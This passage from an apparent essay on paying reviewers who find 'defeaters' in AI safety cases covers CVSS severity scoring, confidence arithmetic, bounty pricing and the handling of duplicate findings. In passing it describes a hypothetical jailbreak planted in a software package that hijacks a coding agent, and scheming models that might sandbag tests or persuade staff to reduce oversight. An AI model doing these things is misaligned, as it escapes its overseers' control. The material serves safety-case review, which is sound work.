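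Participants also disagreed about whether "stored cross-site scripting" requires user interaction. In this attack, someone plants code in a web page that runs when a victim opens the page. FIRST's examples count opening the page as interaction, but only 58% of participants did. If the other answers match NVD's, answering that no interaction is required raises the score from 5.4 to 6.4. This dispute was about the wording of the question, and the "Passive" answer in version 4.0 seems designed to settle it. Wunder's group tested only version 3.1, so their study can't show whether the new answer works.

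Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. That figure slightly overstates the inconsistency, because each person had two chances to change a rating. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down. If adjudicators of defeaters were this inconsistent and each band had its own price, a reviewer would have roughly a two in five chance of getting a different sum if the same adjudicator judged the same defeater again.

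Years of experience with CVSS had no detectable effect on how often participants' answers matched FIRST's guidance. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

The study probably overstates disagreement about ordinary flaws, since the researchers picked metrics they expected to cause trouble. The participants also had less information than they would at work. However, an earlier survey with a different selection of flaws found something similar. According to Wunder and colleagues, Holm and Afridi (2015) had 384 people rate flaws using version 2, and 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity band from NVD's rating.

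Defeaters might be harder to rate consistently than vulnerabilities. The participants in this survey applied a familiar scale to common types of flaw, while an adjudicator would apply a new scale to objections that may have no close precedent. But an adjudicator could spend several hours on a serious objection, whereas a typical CVSS assessment takes five minutes. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters more.

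### Severity and risk

FIRST insists that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it to measure risk. A vulnerability that gives an attacker complete control of a computer is severe even if the computer is switched off and the risk is close to zero. Yet 56% of the survey's participants used CVSS in risk assessments, and only 55% used the optional metrics that adjust a score to circumstances. NVD doesn't supply those adjustments, because it assesses only the Base metrics.

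Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute criticised this practice in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018). According to Wunder's group, they argued that companies often treat the Base score as a risk rating and that the formula lacks empirical or theoretical justification. One of the four, Art Manion, had helped to develop CVSS. In his slides for a talk, *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017), he said he had looked for information to make better decisions about risk and had instead found the immediate severity and impact of a vulnerability, expressed "With numbers".

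One reply in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a mailing-list thread that the security researcher Dave Aitel started in 2019, argues that people in the US government were using the score "in a vacuum", and that this is a basic failure of vulnerability management, not a fault in CVSS. That's a reasonable defence of CVSS as FIRST describes it. But if about half of the experienced users ignore the instructions, designers of a new scale should expect people to use the headline number alone.

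The critics proposed replacing the score with decisions. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) sets out Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses decision trees. Different kinds of organisation use different trees because they make different decisions. A hospital using a simplified tree might first check whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, then whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet, and then whether a patient could get hurt. Each answer selects a branch, and the last branch ends in an instruction such as "fix it today" or "wait for the next scheduled update".

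CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon security team behind SSVC, aims for inputs and outputs that are in words and are not turned into numbers without justification. The team has also rebuilt CVSS 4.0 as a set of decision tables, where a user answers the same questions as in the original but gets a band, such as High, instead of a numerical score.

A tree makes disputes easier to locate, because two adjudicators who reach different verdicts can find the first question they answered differently and argue about that. But people still have to answer the questions. If a tree included the Scope question, 40% of analysts would go down one branch and 60% down the other, and the tree could make the consequences of that disagreement worse if the two branches ended in very different instructions.

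### Which questions have a counterpart in an argument

Some organisations have adapted severity ratings to AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, and Microsoft has a severity classification for flaws in AI systems. These schemes are for flaws in a system, and many defeaters are flaws in an argument. To see how much of the approach would survive the move, it helps to take the CVSS questions in turn:

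| CVSS question | Counterpart for a defeater | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| How far away can the attacker be, and what access does she need? | None, since nobody has to reach a gap in reasoning | Poor |
| Does the attack need special conditions? | The conditions in which the counterclaim is true, such as turbulent wind for a drone | Partial |
| Does another person have to take part? | Whether the failure depends on a human mistake, such as staff emailing out records | Only for defeaters that describe an incident |
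| How badly does the flawed system suffer? | How much support the attacked node loses | Partial, since an argument can't leak or go offline |
| How badly do other systems suffer? | How much support the claims above that node lose | Good |
| Has anyone exploited the flaw? | Whether anyone has demonstrated the failure | Belongs to the standard of proof |
| What protections does this user have? | Other evidence or safeguards that support the same claim | Good |

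Exploitability fits gaps in a safety case worst, and it contributed most of the banner's score. Even a scheming model that looked for gaps in its developer's reasoning would exploit a hole in the monitoring or the sandbox, which are parts of the system rather than the safety case. A missing paragraph in the safety case might explain why nobody noticed the hole, but the model couldn't exploit the omission, and the hole may not exist.

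The question about attacks that have already happened raises the separate problem of how the strength of proof should affect a severity score. In version 3.1, the Report Confidence metric let analysts lower the score of a doubtful report, but only by 8% at most. An unconfirmed report of a flaw with a Base score of 9.8 would still score 9.1, which is Critical. If payments worked like that, an unconfirmed defeater would earn almost as much as a proven one. An adjudicator should decide whether a defeater holds before rating its severity, and the rating should not depend on the strength of the proof. FIRST removed Report Confidence in version 4.0.

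CVSS also has too few levels for the severe harms that AI safety cases are often about. Version 4.0 lets an organisation mark a flaw as a threat to human safety, but it has a single value for everything from a major injury to one person upwards. A flaw that could break someone's leg gets the same value as one that could help start a pandemic. That is tolerable when deciding which software to update first, but a scale for defeaters would need to record separately how bad the accident would be if the top claim were false.

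The way CVSS handles the answers is still worth copying. FIRST defines every possible answer in a public document and requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers too, as a short code. A reviewer who thinks her defeater was worth more could then dispute one answer instead of the whole rating. One participant in the survey by Wunder's group wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring".

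CVSS version 4.0 also labels each score with the groups of metrics used to produce it. "CVSS-B" means Base metrics only, and "CVSS-BE" means that the analyst also considered a particular user's environment. Similar labels would have helped in METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, where only outside evidence kept every issue below "critical". Two labelled ratings, one for the argument as written and one that includes outside evidence, would have shown readers how much that evidence mattered.

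### A serious jailbreak and a missing step

Suppose the safety case for the coding agent includes the assumption that attackers can take over the agent completely. Its conclusion is that staff are safe anyway, because the sandbox contains the agent and the monitor checks its code before anyone runs it elsewhere. A researcher then hides a jailbreak in a software package. Whenever an employee asks the agent to work on that package, the agent obeys the researcher, who can read, change or delete everything in the sandbox.

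Under version 3.1, this is an easy network attack that needs no privileges but requires an employee to do something. With total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, it scores 8.8, which is High. An analyst who thought the damage crossed a security boundary would get 9.6, which is Critical. If the company marks everything in the sandbox as unimportant, the Environmental metrics reduce 8.8 to 6.9, which is still the top of the Medium range.

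The jailbreak isn't a defeater because it doesn't weaken the safety argument, which assumed that it would happen. The developer may well want to fix it, and an ordinary bounty might pay for finding it. It would become a defeater if it also got harmful code past the monitor.

The opposite case is a missing step that harms nobody. For example, METR found that Anthropic's report lacked an argument that AI research would be automated before other fields. The omission doesn't reveal a secret, alter a file or switch anything off, so all three impact answers are "None" and the CVSS score is zero whatever the other answers are. But without that step, evidence about AI research is only weak evidence about work on biological weapons, and the claim that there is very little risk in any field loses much of its support.

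Analysts probably wouldn't accept the score of zero. The survey included the banner disclosure because it belongs to a class of weaknesses that do no damage by themselves, and FIRST's rule gives such flaws a severity of None. Only about 9% of participants gave it that rating, and about 7% did so for a similar weakness, a missing protection on a website's cookies. One participant wrote that a score of zero wouldn't represent the severity. Another admitted choosing "Physical" as the attack vector, which means the attacker has to touch the machine, just to force the score down to Low. For the banner, that answer lowers the score from 5.3 to 2.4. An adjudicator who had to use CVSS on a gap in an argument would face the same temptation, and might choose an attack vector just to reach a total that looked about right.

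## How could the severity of a defeater be rated and priced?

A rating scale for defeaters has to separate those that invalidate a safety case from those that barely affect it. The count from eliminative argumentation can't do this, because it gives every doubt the same weight. Suppose the coding agent's developer has listed ten defeaters and eliminated eight, for a count of 8|10. One of the remaining two is that the agent can reach the internet through the package server. The other is that the engineer who checked the network settings forgot to record the date. Eliminating either would raise the count to 9|10, so a developer who paid by the count would pay the same for both. A reviewer could also triple her payment for one doubt by splitting it into three.

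*Assurance 2.0* ties confidence to the severity of defeaters as well as their number. But severity could mean at least four things: how much support the top claim loses, how much harm would follow if that claim were false, how likely the doubt is to be real, or how much the repair would cost.

### How much support the top claim loses

The most direct measure of a defeater's severity is how much support the argument loses. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes ways to calculate confidence in a claim from the probabilities of the claims below it. An adjudicator could calculate this confidence with and without the defeater and take the difference as the severity.

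Suppose the top claim needs three subclaims, each with a probability of 0.95. Suppose also that they are independent, so learning whether one is true reveals nothing about the others. The top claim then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857. If a defeater cuts one subclaim's probability to 0.5, the top claim's probability falls to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.451.

Now suppose the case has two independent lines of argument, each with a probability of 0.9, and either one is enough to establish the top claim. The case fails only if both lines fail, so the probability that it holds is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99. Lowering one line's probability to 0.5 gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.95, and lowering both to 0.5 gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

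| Argument and damage | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three subclaims, all needed; one drops to 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.451 | 0.406 |
| Two lines, either enough; one drops to 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Two lines, either enough; both drop to 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Similar damage to a single claim therefore harms the top claim ten times as much in the first argument as in the second. A defeater that affects both lines does six times as much damage as one that affects a single line. The one that affects both may look minor on a diagram, perhaps a note about a test method near the bottom, but it is worth much more than it appears.

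Even 0.24 is probably too low, because the calculation still treats the two lines as independent after the defeater has shown that they share a weakness. That assumption is wrong in the cases where defeaters matter most. If the test method is flawed, both lines fail together, and if it isn't, both are as good as before. For each line to end up at 0.5, the chance that the method is sound must be 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. The top claim's probability is then 0.56 × 0.99, or about 0.55, a fall of 0.44.

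Bloomfield and Rushby give an engineering example of the problem. A developer might claim that two programs on one computer can't interfere with each other's timing and, separately, that they can't interfere with each other's memory. The same operating system core may enforce both, so one bug there could make both claims false.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also offers a more cautious method for arguments that need all their subclaims, which is to add up the doubts. Three subclaims at 0.95 have doubts of 0.05 each, which sum to 0.15, so the top claim has a probability of at least 0.85. If one of the subclaims is at 0.5 instead, the minimum is 0.40. The paper lists independence as an assumption of this method too, but the minimum holds without it, because the chance that at least one subclaim fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing.

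### Why these numbers shouldn't set prices directly

The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to estimate the probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both methods to part of a case about cyberattacks, which claims that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The example uses seven hypothetical probabilities, ranging from 0.6 to 0.9. Multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.17. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 1 gives a negative number, which the paper rounds up to zero. If a developer paid for the fall in confidence by the second method, it would pay nothing for any defeater in this example, because confidence would already be zero and couldn't fall further.

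To reach 95% confidence by either method, all seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%, and this is only a fragment of a case. Confidence can fall much lower in larger cases. Bloomfield and Rushby take a claim that depends on four others, each of which depends on four more, and so on for four levels. With a confidence of 0.99 in everything at the bottom, the top claim gets 0.07. A developer who spells out every assumption can therefore end up with a lower number than one who leaves out half of them. The method allows manual adjustments to correct for this, but whoever makes them would then be setting the price.

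A developer could also lower its bill by adding to the argument. If a case has one line of argument with a probability of 0.9 and a defeater cuts it to 0.5, confidence falls by 0.4. If the developer adds a second line with a claimed probability of 0.9, the same defeater lowers confidence by only 0.04. The second line might be a good safeguard or padding, so the adjudicator would have to judge it before rating any defeater.

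Rebutting defeaters cause a different problem. If the agent fetches a single web page, the subclaim "the agent cannot reach the open internet" is false, so its value drops to zero and so does the whole product. The drop is the same whether the agent can reach one harmless server or any site. A fairer rating would measure how much support remains after the developer replaces the false claim with the strongest true one, such as "the agent can reach only the package server".

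*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that a panel of language models could supply the probabilities. It adapts the Delphi method, which elicits estimates from a group of experts, by replacing the experts with models. This would make the probabilities easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute values, partly because people judge the same evidence so differently. They use the calculations to find weak spots and compare options within a case. A panel could likewise use them to check whether it has ranked two defeaters sensibly, and give its verdict in words.

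METR's "minor", "significant" and "critical" are a reasonable start, since they already refer to the effect on a report's key conclusion. For a safety case, the definitions might be:

- Critical: if the defeater holds, the rest of the case doesn't give adequate support for the top claim.
- Significant: the top claim keeps some support, but the developer needs new evidence or a narrower claim before relying on it.
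- Minor: something lower down needs correcting, but a careful reader would believe the top claim about as much as before.

To choose between them, a rater would identify which claims lose support, look for another argument that reaches the top claim without those claims, and check whether the defeater damages that argument too. These steps capture most of what the arithmetic shows, and nobody has to decide between 0.9 and 0.95. Raters will still disagree about what counts as adequate support.

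### Harm, likelihood and the cost of repair

The second possible measure is the harm that would follow if the top claim were false. A gap in the case for a model that might help someone make a virus seems to deserve a higher payment than a gap in the case for a spelling checker. But most cases have a single top claim, so the harm can't be used to rank defeaters within the same case.

The harm threshold in a safety case can help to set the budget for a whole review. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp's draft safety case claims that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death,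 or more than one casualty. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case used a threshold of $1 billion, so a funder could sensibly spend more on searching that case for defeaters. However, a threshold gives only the least harm that counts, so a loss above $10 million could be $11 million or $11 billion.

Likelihood, the third measure, is useful for deciding which doubts to investigate before an adjudicator has ruled. It shouldn't count again once the adjudicator has upheld a defeater. How often the flaw would make a difference still matters, but it belongs in the rating of lost support. For example, the claim that a drone flies safely loses far more support if its safety case ignores a kind of turbulence that occurs every afternoon than if it ignores one that occurs once a decade.

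The cost of repair is the easiest of the four to measure, because the developer can count the hours, and a flaw that forces it to rebuild the argument is often a deep one. But a serious flaw can be inexpensive to repair, and an expensive repair can matter little. A mail filter that stops the coding agent's victims from sending out customer records might take an afternoon to install, though without it the company could lose every record it has. Repeating the two-week sandbox test would cost much more and might change nothing. The developer also chooses the repair and reports its cost. If the payment rose with that cost, the developer would have the most reason to fight a finding when the problem was already expensive to fix.

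Defeaters within a case should be ranked by how much support each one removes, and the possible harm should influence the budget. The cost of repair should not affect the price.

### How recent work ranks defeaters

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes an order in which a developer should investigate its open defeaters. Doubts about the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would require the widest changes. The developer then scores the rest on a formula, which with equal weights is:

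Priority = (probability that the defeater holds + impact) ÷ effort to resolve it

Impact here means how much confidence in the top claim would rise if someone refuted the defeater. The example compares two defeaters from the cyberattack case. The first is that ordinary novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, which casts doubt on a claim that monitoring would catch any novel attack within a day. The second is that managers under pressure to keep a system running have ignored shutdown rules. With hypothetical inputs, the first scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38 and the second scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85.

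Impact has almost no effect on these scores. If the undetected attacks had an impact of zero, they would still score 1.25 and rank first. The paper notes that the impact values are about a tenth the size of the probabilities and advises developers to test different weights. Multiplying probability by impact would work better, since a doubt with no impact would then score zero, however probable it was.

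Dividing by effort also makes the formula a poor guide to payment. A developer with a long list of doubts should deal with the easy ones early, but a reviewer shouldn't earn less for doing difficult work.

Barrett and colleagues give a severity to each of 18 defeaters in RobotCorp's case, which is closer to what a payment scheme would need. They rate six High, ten Moderate and one Low, and call the remaining one "structural". The structural defeater is that an AI might use strategies no human would, so comparing it with humans could understate the risk.

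Their ratings follow the same pattern as the arithmetic. One branch of RobotCorp's case borrows DeepMind's argument that the model can't scheme because it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. The tests of each ability form a separate line of argument, since lacking either one is supposed to be enough. Barrett and colleagues rate the weaknesses in each set of tests as Moderate. But they give a High rating to the objection that both sets rely on the same method, and to the concern that RobotCorp's four layers of code review might all fail for the same reason.

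The ratings depend heavily on the rest of the case. RobotCorp adds code review and physical limits on its robots, so many defeaters that would defeat the borrowed argument on its own do less damage here. For example, one defeater is that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. Barrett and colleagues rate it High for the borrowed branch and inapplicable to the others. Each defeater therefore needs a new rating in each case, so a library of defeaters with standard severities, like NVD's scores for software flaws, would not work for safety cases.

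The table gives reasons for many of its ratings, but it doesn't define the levels, and the reasons mix several measures. A vague definition is rated Moderate because the gap "can be closed", which is about repair. The risk that employees will change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways is rated High because better evidence can't solve it. Yet another problem, which RobotCorp can't solve by deferring to established practice, is rated only Moderate. The group that assigned the ratings also wrote the case and compiled the defeaters, which is fine for trying out a method but gives little evidence of whether independent raters would agree.

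The Defeater Card, the documentation template by Gohar and colleagues, separates some of these questions. Its severity field covers how badly the defeater damages the reasoning, what consequences it has, and whether it is a probable or theoretical weakness. Their completed card for the drone rates its defeater "Moderate-to-High". That rating might be useful to an engineer, but it would lead to a dispute over payment if Moderate paid $8,000 and High paid $50,000.

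One suggested proxy for severity is the number of affected nodes. This works when a defeater hits several separate branches. But if the count includes every claim above the damaged one, a defeater at the bottom of a long chain scores higher than one that breaks the final step to the top claim, simply because more claims sit above it. A developer could also change the score by drawing the diagram differently.

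### Bands, pots and expected losses

Nobody seems to have published a price list for safety case defeaters, so the sums in these examples are invented.

Under fixed bands, a minor defeater might earn $1,000, a significant one $8,000 and a critical one $50,000. Reviewers can then work out what a finding would earn before they start. The drawback is that a borderline defeater could earn either $8,000 or $50,000, depending on who rates it and when. Narrowing the gaps between bands would make rating mistakes less costly, but would also reduce the reward for looking for critical defeaters. Alternatively, when two panel members choose neighbouring bands, the reviewer could be paid the average, which in this case would be $29,000.

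A shared pot fixes the total instead. Suppose the developer puts up $100,000, and minor, significant and critical defeaters earn 1, 8 and 50 points. If the panel upholds one critical defeater, four significant ones and 18 minor ones, there are 50 + 32 + 18 = 100 points, each worth $1,000. If the panel also upholds another 100 minor defeaters, each point is worth $500, and the reward for the critical defeater falls from $50,000 to $25,000. If the panel upholds only two defeaters, both minor, each earns $50,000, which is far too much for a minor defeater. A maximum price per point would prevent such overpayment, but there is no equally simple way to prevent the dilution.

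A fixed pot reduces one conflict of interest, because the developer saves nothing by arguing a rating down as long as the whole sum goes to reviewers. However, reviewers gain by attacking each other's findings. That may produce some useful criticism, but it would discourage them from sharing half-formed ideas.

The most principled method might be to pay a share of the expected loss that the finding avoids. Bloomfield and Rushby supply the link between confidence in an argument and the chance of an accident. If the top claim is that the system has no fault that could cause a critical failure, then:

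P(failure) = P(failure if faulty) × (1 − confidence)

In the example with three subclaims, confidence fell from 0.857 to 0.451, so the second factor rises by 0.406. Suppose a faulty system would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 million accident during the period the case covers. The expected loss then rises by 0.406 × 0.001 × $10 million = $4,060. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the expected loss rises by $406,000.

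Few developers could defend a figure like 1 in 1,000, though, and the price is proportional to it. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that aircraft regulators seem to assume that a faulty system will fail, which sets that probability to 1. The defeater with the $10 million accident would then be worth $4.06 million instead of $4,060.

Even a good defeater reduces the expected loss only if the developer responds by changing something that matters. METR's objections to Anthropic's employee survey, for example, would have earned little by this method if Opus 4.6 was safe all along. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counted only its own losses would offer reviewers too little. That would be a reason for a government or an insurer to contribute.

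Fixed bands are probably the best choice for a first trial, because reviewers can understand them and nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### Caps, and who sets the prices

A developer will want to limit what it could owe. With a budget of $200,000, it might reserve $100,000 for critical defeaters and cap total payments for minor ones at $20,000, leaving $80,000 for those in between. The cap would prevent many small corrections from using up the money for serious defeaters.

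Minor defeaters should still be recorded after the money for them runs out, because they can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by the risk they pose. Even one "significant" doubt is too risky to accept. A single "minor" doubt is tolerable, but many together may not be. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten might be acceptable but 100 would not. "Negligible" doubts are harmless even in large numbers. So if a review produces 100 minor defeaters of a similar kind, the panel should consider whether together they amount to a significant one.

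If the budget for serious defeaters runs out, the case isn't ready, and the review should stop until the developer has revised it. The developer should still pay the full price for every valid submission that arrived before the stop. Otherwise it could set a tiny budget and get the rest of the findings for free. This means the cap can't be completely firm, and the developer would need a reserve to cover payments above it.

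The developer shouldn't set the bands alone, since it would save money by defining "critical" so narrowly that nothing qualified. Reviewers would gain from defining it too broadly. The panel that rates defeaters shouldn't set the bands either, because it could adjust its own prices to avoid awkward decisions. An outside funder or a regulator could set minimum prices, with the developer free to offer more, and the panel could then apply published definitions with worked examples. Someone should have to justify the numbers. For example, Barrett and colleagues include in their own list of defeaters that nobody derived RobotCorp's target of 1 in 10,000.

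The initial prices will probably be wrong. The organisers of Generative Red Team 2 had to raise their main bounty after one day. The rules could allow price increases during a review and apply them to earlier submissions too. They could forbid cuts, because reviewers may already have worked for weeks expecting the advertised price.

### Rating a defeater again after the repair

A defeater's severity can change when the developer revises the case. Barrett and colleagues expect to drop the branch borrowed from DeepMind from any future version of RobotCorp's case. Eleven of their 18 defeaters, including three of the six rated High, attack that branch and would no longer matter without it. If payment depended on severity after the revision, outside reviewers who had found those eleven would earn nothing, even though objections like theirs are a good reason to drop the branch.

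The payment should depend on the version the reviewer read. The panel could publish a second rating for the revised version to show readers what risk remains, without changing the payment. METR's practice of dropping issues that Anthropic was about to correct is fine for informing readers about the final report, but it would be an unfair way to calculate a fee.

Sometimes a defeater turns out to be more serious than it looked. A reviewer might receive $1,000 for pointing out that a test covered an old version of the sandbox, and three months later the developer might discover that the new version leaks. She didn't prove that it leaked, but she showed the developer where to look. The rules could let the panel raise a rating for up to a year and pay the difference. If a defeater turns out to be less serious, the panel shouldn't demand money back unless the reviewer made up her evidence. Few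 people would do the work if they might have to return their pay.

### Paying for the search

A price based only on severity doesn't reflect the time and money needed to find the defeater. In the invented case, a reviewer could discover in ten minutes that neither subclaim covers the agent's messages to staff. Showing that the messages can persuade people takes a mock company, ten volunteers and perhaps $20,000. If all critical defeaters pay $50,000, reviewers will start with whatever they can check by reading, and may never reach the claims that need an experiment.

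The review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* took four person-months, so a similarly thorough search would cost $60,000 at an assumed $15,000 per person-month. Suppose a team planning such a search thinks it has a one in five chance of finding a critical defeater and expects to find nothing else. It would need a reward of $300,000 to break even on average, and four in five such teams would still lose their $60,000. With a $50,000 reward, the expected payment would be only $10,000, so the team would have no financial reason to start.

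Minor findings won't cover the team's costs. At $1,000 each, the team would need 60 of them, and that pressure would lead it to spend its time looking for loose definitions and missing dates.

The developer could pay part of the cost whatever the outcome. If it paid the team a $50,000 fee for an agreed search, only $10,000 of the cost would remain, and a one in five chance of a $50,000 reward would exactly cover that on average. The team would have to say beforehand which claims it would examine and how, and afterwards report what it checked even if it found nothing. The report would also make an absence of findings easier to interpret, because when an open bounty attracts no valid submissions, outsiders can't tell whether people searched hard and failed or never looked.

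A fee makes less sense for people who submit a single objection after reading the case. For them, the developer could announce higher prices for defeaters of nodes that are expensive to test, such as an extra $20,000 for a defeater that requires a trial with volunteers. It should set each node's premium before the review starts, based on the estimated cost of a competent search. Paying for the hours reviewers report would reward them for working slowly or overstating their hours.

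## Who is paid when findings repeat, overlap or are incomplete?

Several reviewers will notice the same weak step, some will find only part of a problem, and some will report a doubt the developer had already recorded. A price list alone can't determine what to pay them. At a hypothetical price of $50,000 for a critical defeater, two reports of what may be one flaw could cost the developer $50,000 or $100,000, depending on whether the adjudicator decides they describe the same flaw.

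### Three tests of sameness

The easiest test for duplicates is whether two submissions attack the same node in the argument. GitLab's *Vulnerability deduplication process* describes a similar test for automated security scanners. It treats two findings as duplicates if they come from the same type of scan, point to the same location and share an identifier. Software can apply this test without understanding either finding.

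Bounty platforms more often identify duplicates by their underlying cause. CodeHawks, which runs contests to find flaws in code, treats two reports of one missing check as duplicates even if one researcher calls it a high-severity loss of funds and the other a low-severity loss of precision. Sherlock's *Criteria for Issue Validity*, the rules for its old contests, let judges group findings even in different programs if the programmers had made the same conceptual mistake, though judges could still separate findings whose code, impact or fix differed.

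The remaining test is whether one repair would fix both findings. According to Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, a finding that resembles another but needs a separate change is unique and earns its own reward. Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, findings are duplicates if they share a root cause, which judges check by asking whether a reasonable fix for that cause would stop both.

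The list of defeaters in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows how often these tests disagree. A label such as D1.1-2 means the second defeater of claim C1.1.

| Pair | Same node? | Same cause? | Same repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1.1-1 and D1.1-2 | Yes | No | Yes, according to the reviewers |
| D1.1-1 and D1.1.2-2 | No | Partly | Partly |
| D1.1.1.1-2 and D1.1.1.1-3 | Yes | No | Yes, according to the reviewers |
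| D1.2.1.2-1 and D1.2.2.2-1 | No | Yes | Unclear, since the reviewers suggest none |

Objection D1.1-1 is that a stealthy model could get the facts it needs from its prompt. Objection D1.1-2 is that situational awareness alone could be enough, because the model might persuade employees to reduce oversight, or might not need to hide if they approve of what it is doing. The reviewers recommend the same repair for each, which is to show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness instead of at least one of them.

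D1.1-1 and D1.1-2 lead to the same recommendation, but two reviewers who found one each should both earn the full price. DeepMind has to show that Gemini lacks both stealth and situational awareness only because both objections hold. If DeepMind had received only D1.1-1, it could have stopped relying on its tests of situational awareness and rested the case on Gemini's lack of stealth. This would answer the worry about stealthy models but not D1.1-2, which concerns models without stealth. If DeepMind had received only D1.1-2, it could have rested the case on the lack of situational awareness, and D1.1-1 would still stand.

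The adjudicator would therefore do better to ask whether the smallest reasonable repair that answers one defeater would also answer the other. The repair the developer actually makes is the wrong test, because a large enough repair can answer unrelated defeaters. The fictional RobotCorp, for example, could remove eleven defeaters by dropping one branch of its case, even though they raise different doubts. The repair also has to be reasonable, because a developer could answer almost any objection by narrowing the top claim until it no longer supported the decision to deploy.

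The second pair overlaps only partly. D1.1.2-2 challenges the lower claim, that causing severe harm takes at least basic situational awareness. Its objection is that the model's surroundings might supply the missing information or access, for instance through leaked credentials or a privileged account. Keeping deployment details out of the prompt would address the information part, which D1.1-1 also covers, but the model could still have the privileged account. If D1.1-1 arrived first, I would treat the information part of D1.1.2-2 as a duplicate and pay for the access part.

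The entries in the third pair give different reasons why a model might need less stealth than a human. One is that it acts faster, and the other is that it gets more opportunities. Making the agent wait for approval would address its speed, but an agent with a thousand chances might still succeed once, so the entries count as two defeaters under the smallest-repair test.

The last pair is the hardest. The reviewers say that both entries describe "the same underlying issue", which is that Gemini may have done badly on the tests for some reason other than inability, such as sandbagging. One entry applies this to the tests of stealth and the other to the tests of situational awareness. Checking one set of tests for sandbagging wouldn't rule it out in the other, so the entries would count as two defeaters under the repair test. But a reviewer could then write one paragraph about sandbagging and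 submit it against every test in the case. When one person submits the same cause against several nodes, the adjudicator should treat it as a single defeater and rate the combined damage, which may be much greater than the damage at any one node.

The cause test has the opposite weakness. In broad terms, nearly every objection to DeepMind's tests has the same cause, which is that tests may not reflect real use. An adjudicator who grouped findings that broadly would pay once for half a dozen separate problems.

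### Paying the first finder or all of them

When two submissions count as the same, the developer can pay only the first finder or divide the reward between them. Under Sherlock's *Criteria for Bug Bounty reports validity*, a later report of the same root cause earns nothing, even if the flaw is still there, and timestamps determine which report came first.

Paying only the first reviewer to report a defeater is simple and encourages quick reporting. Reviewers also gain nothing by submitting a finding twice under different names. But the rule encourages them to submit a thin report today instead of a good one next week, which is a problem when the objection may need a trial in a mock company. If two equally fast reviewers find the same critical defeater, each has an even chance of $50,000. That is worth $25,000 on average, the same as an equal split, but a reviewer who has spent $20,000 on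 a trial may not be able to afford being paid nothing.

Contests usually divide the reward because everyone searches the same code at the same time. Code4rena introduced the best-known formula for this. The platform is closing, and its clients and researchers are moving to a competitor, Immunefi, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'* (2026). BlockBeats' *Code4rena has announced its shutdown* (2026) dates the announcement to May and reports that contests already under way would finish as usual. The formula is still a useful model, and its weaknesses are easy to calculate.

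Under Code4rena's *Awarding*, if n people find the same high-severity flaw, each receives this many shares of the prize pool:

10 × 0.85^(n − 1) ÷ n

A medium-severity flaw starts at 3 instead of 10. Dividing by n splits the shares equally among the finders, and the other factor shrinks the total by 15% for each extra finder. The best report in each group also gets a 30% bonus, which I leave out of the calculations below. An earlier version used 0.9 instead of 0.85, and the worked examples of past awards in Code4rena's *Historical info* fit 0.9.

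The shrinking total is meant to reward people for finding what others miss. In Code4rena's sample calculation, the only person to find one high-severity flaw received $4,799, while the 19 submissions describing another earned about $201 combined.

That seems too steep for a safety case. A defeater that 19 people notice can be as damaging as one noticed by a single person, and the developer evidently missed it or chose not to mention it. But the developer learns almost nothing from the nineteenth report, so there is no reason to pay 19 times.

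### Submitting the same finding twice

Code4rena counts repeat submissions from one person or team as a single submission, so somebody who wants a larger share needs a second account under another name. Whether this pays depends on the payout formula and on whether anyone else has found the flaw.

| Situation | Code4rena now (0.85) | Older formula (0.9) | Cantina's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finder | 10 | 10 | 10 |
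| Two finders, each | 4.25 | 4.5 | 5.56 |
| Three finders, each | 2.41 | 2.7 | 3.85 |
| One person with two accounts, no other finder | 8.5 | 9 | 11.11 |
| One person with two accounts, one other finder | 4.82 | 5.4 | 7.69 |

Under either version of Code4rena's formula, a lone finder loses by also submitting the flaw from a second account, because the two accounts together get 8.5 or 9 instead of 10. If one other person has found the flaw, however, using a second account is profitable. Under the older formula, the cheat gets two shares of 2.7, or 5.4 in total, instead of the 4.5 she would get honestly, and the other finder's share drops from 4.5 to 2.7.

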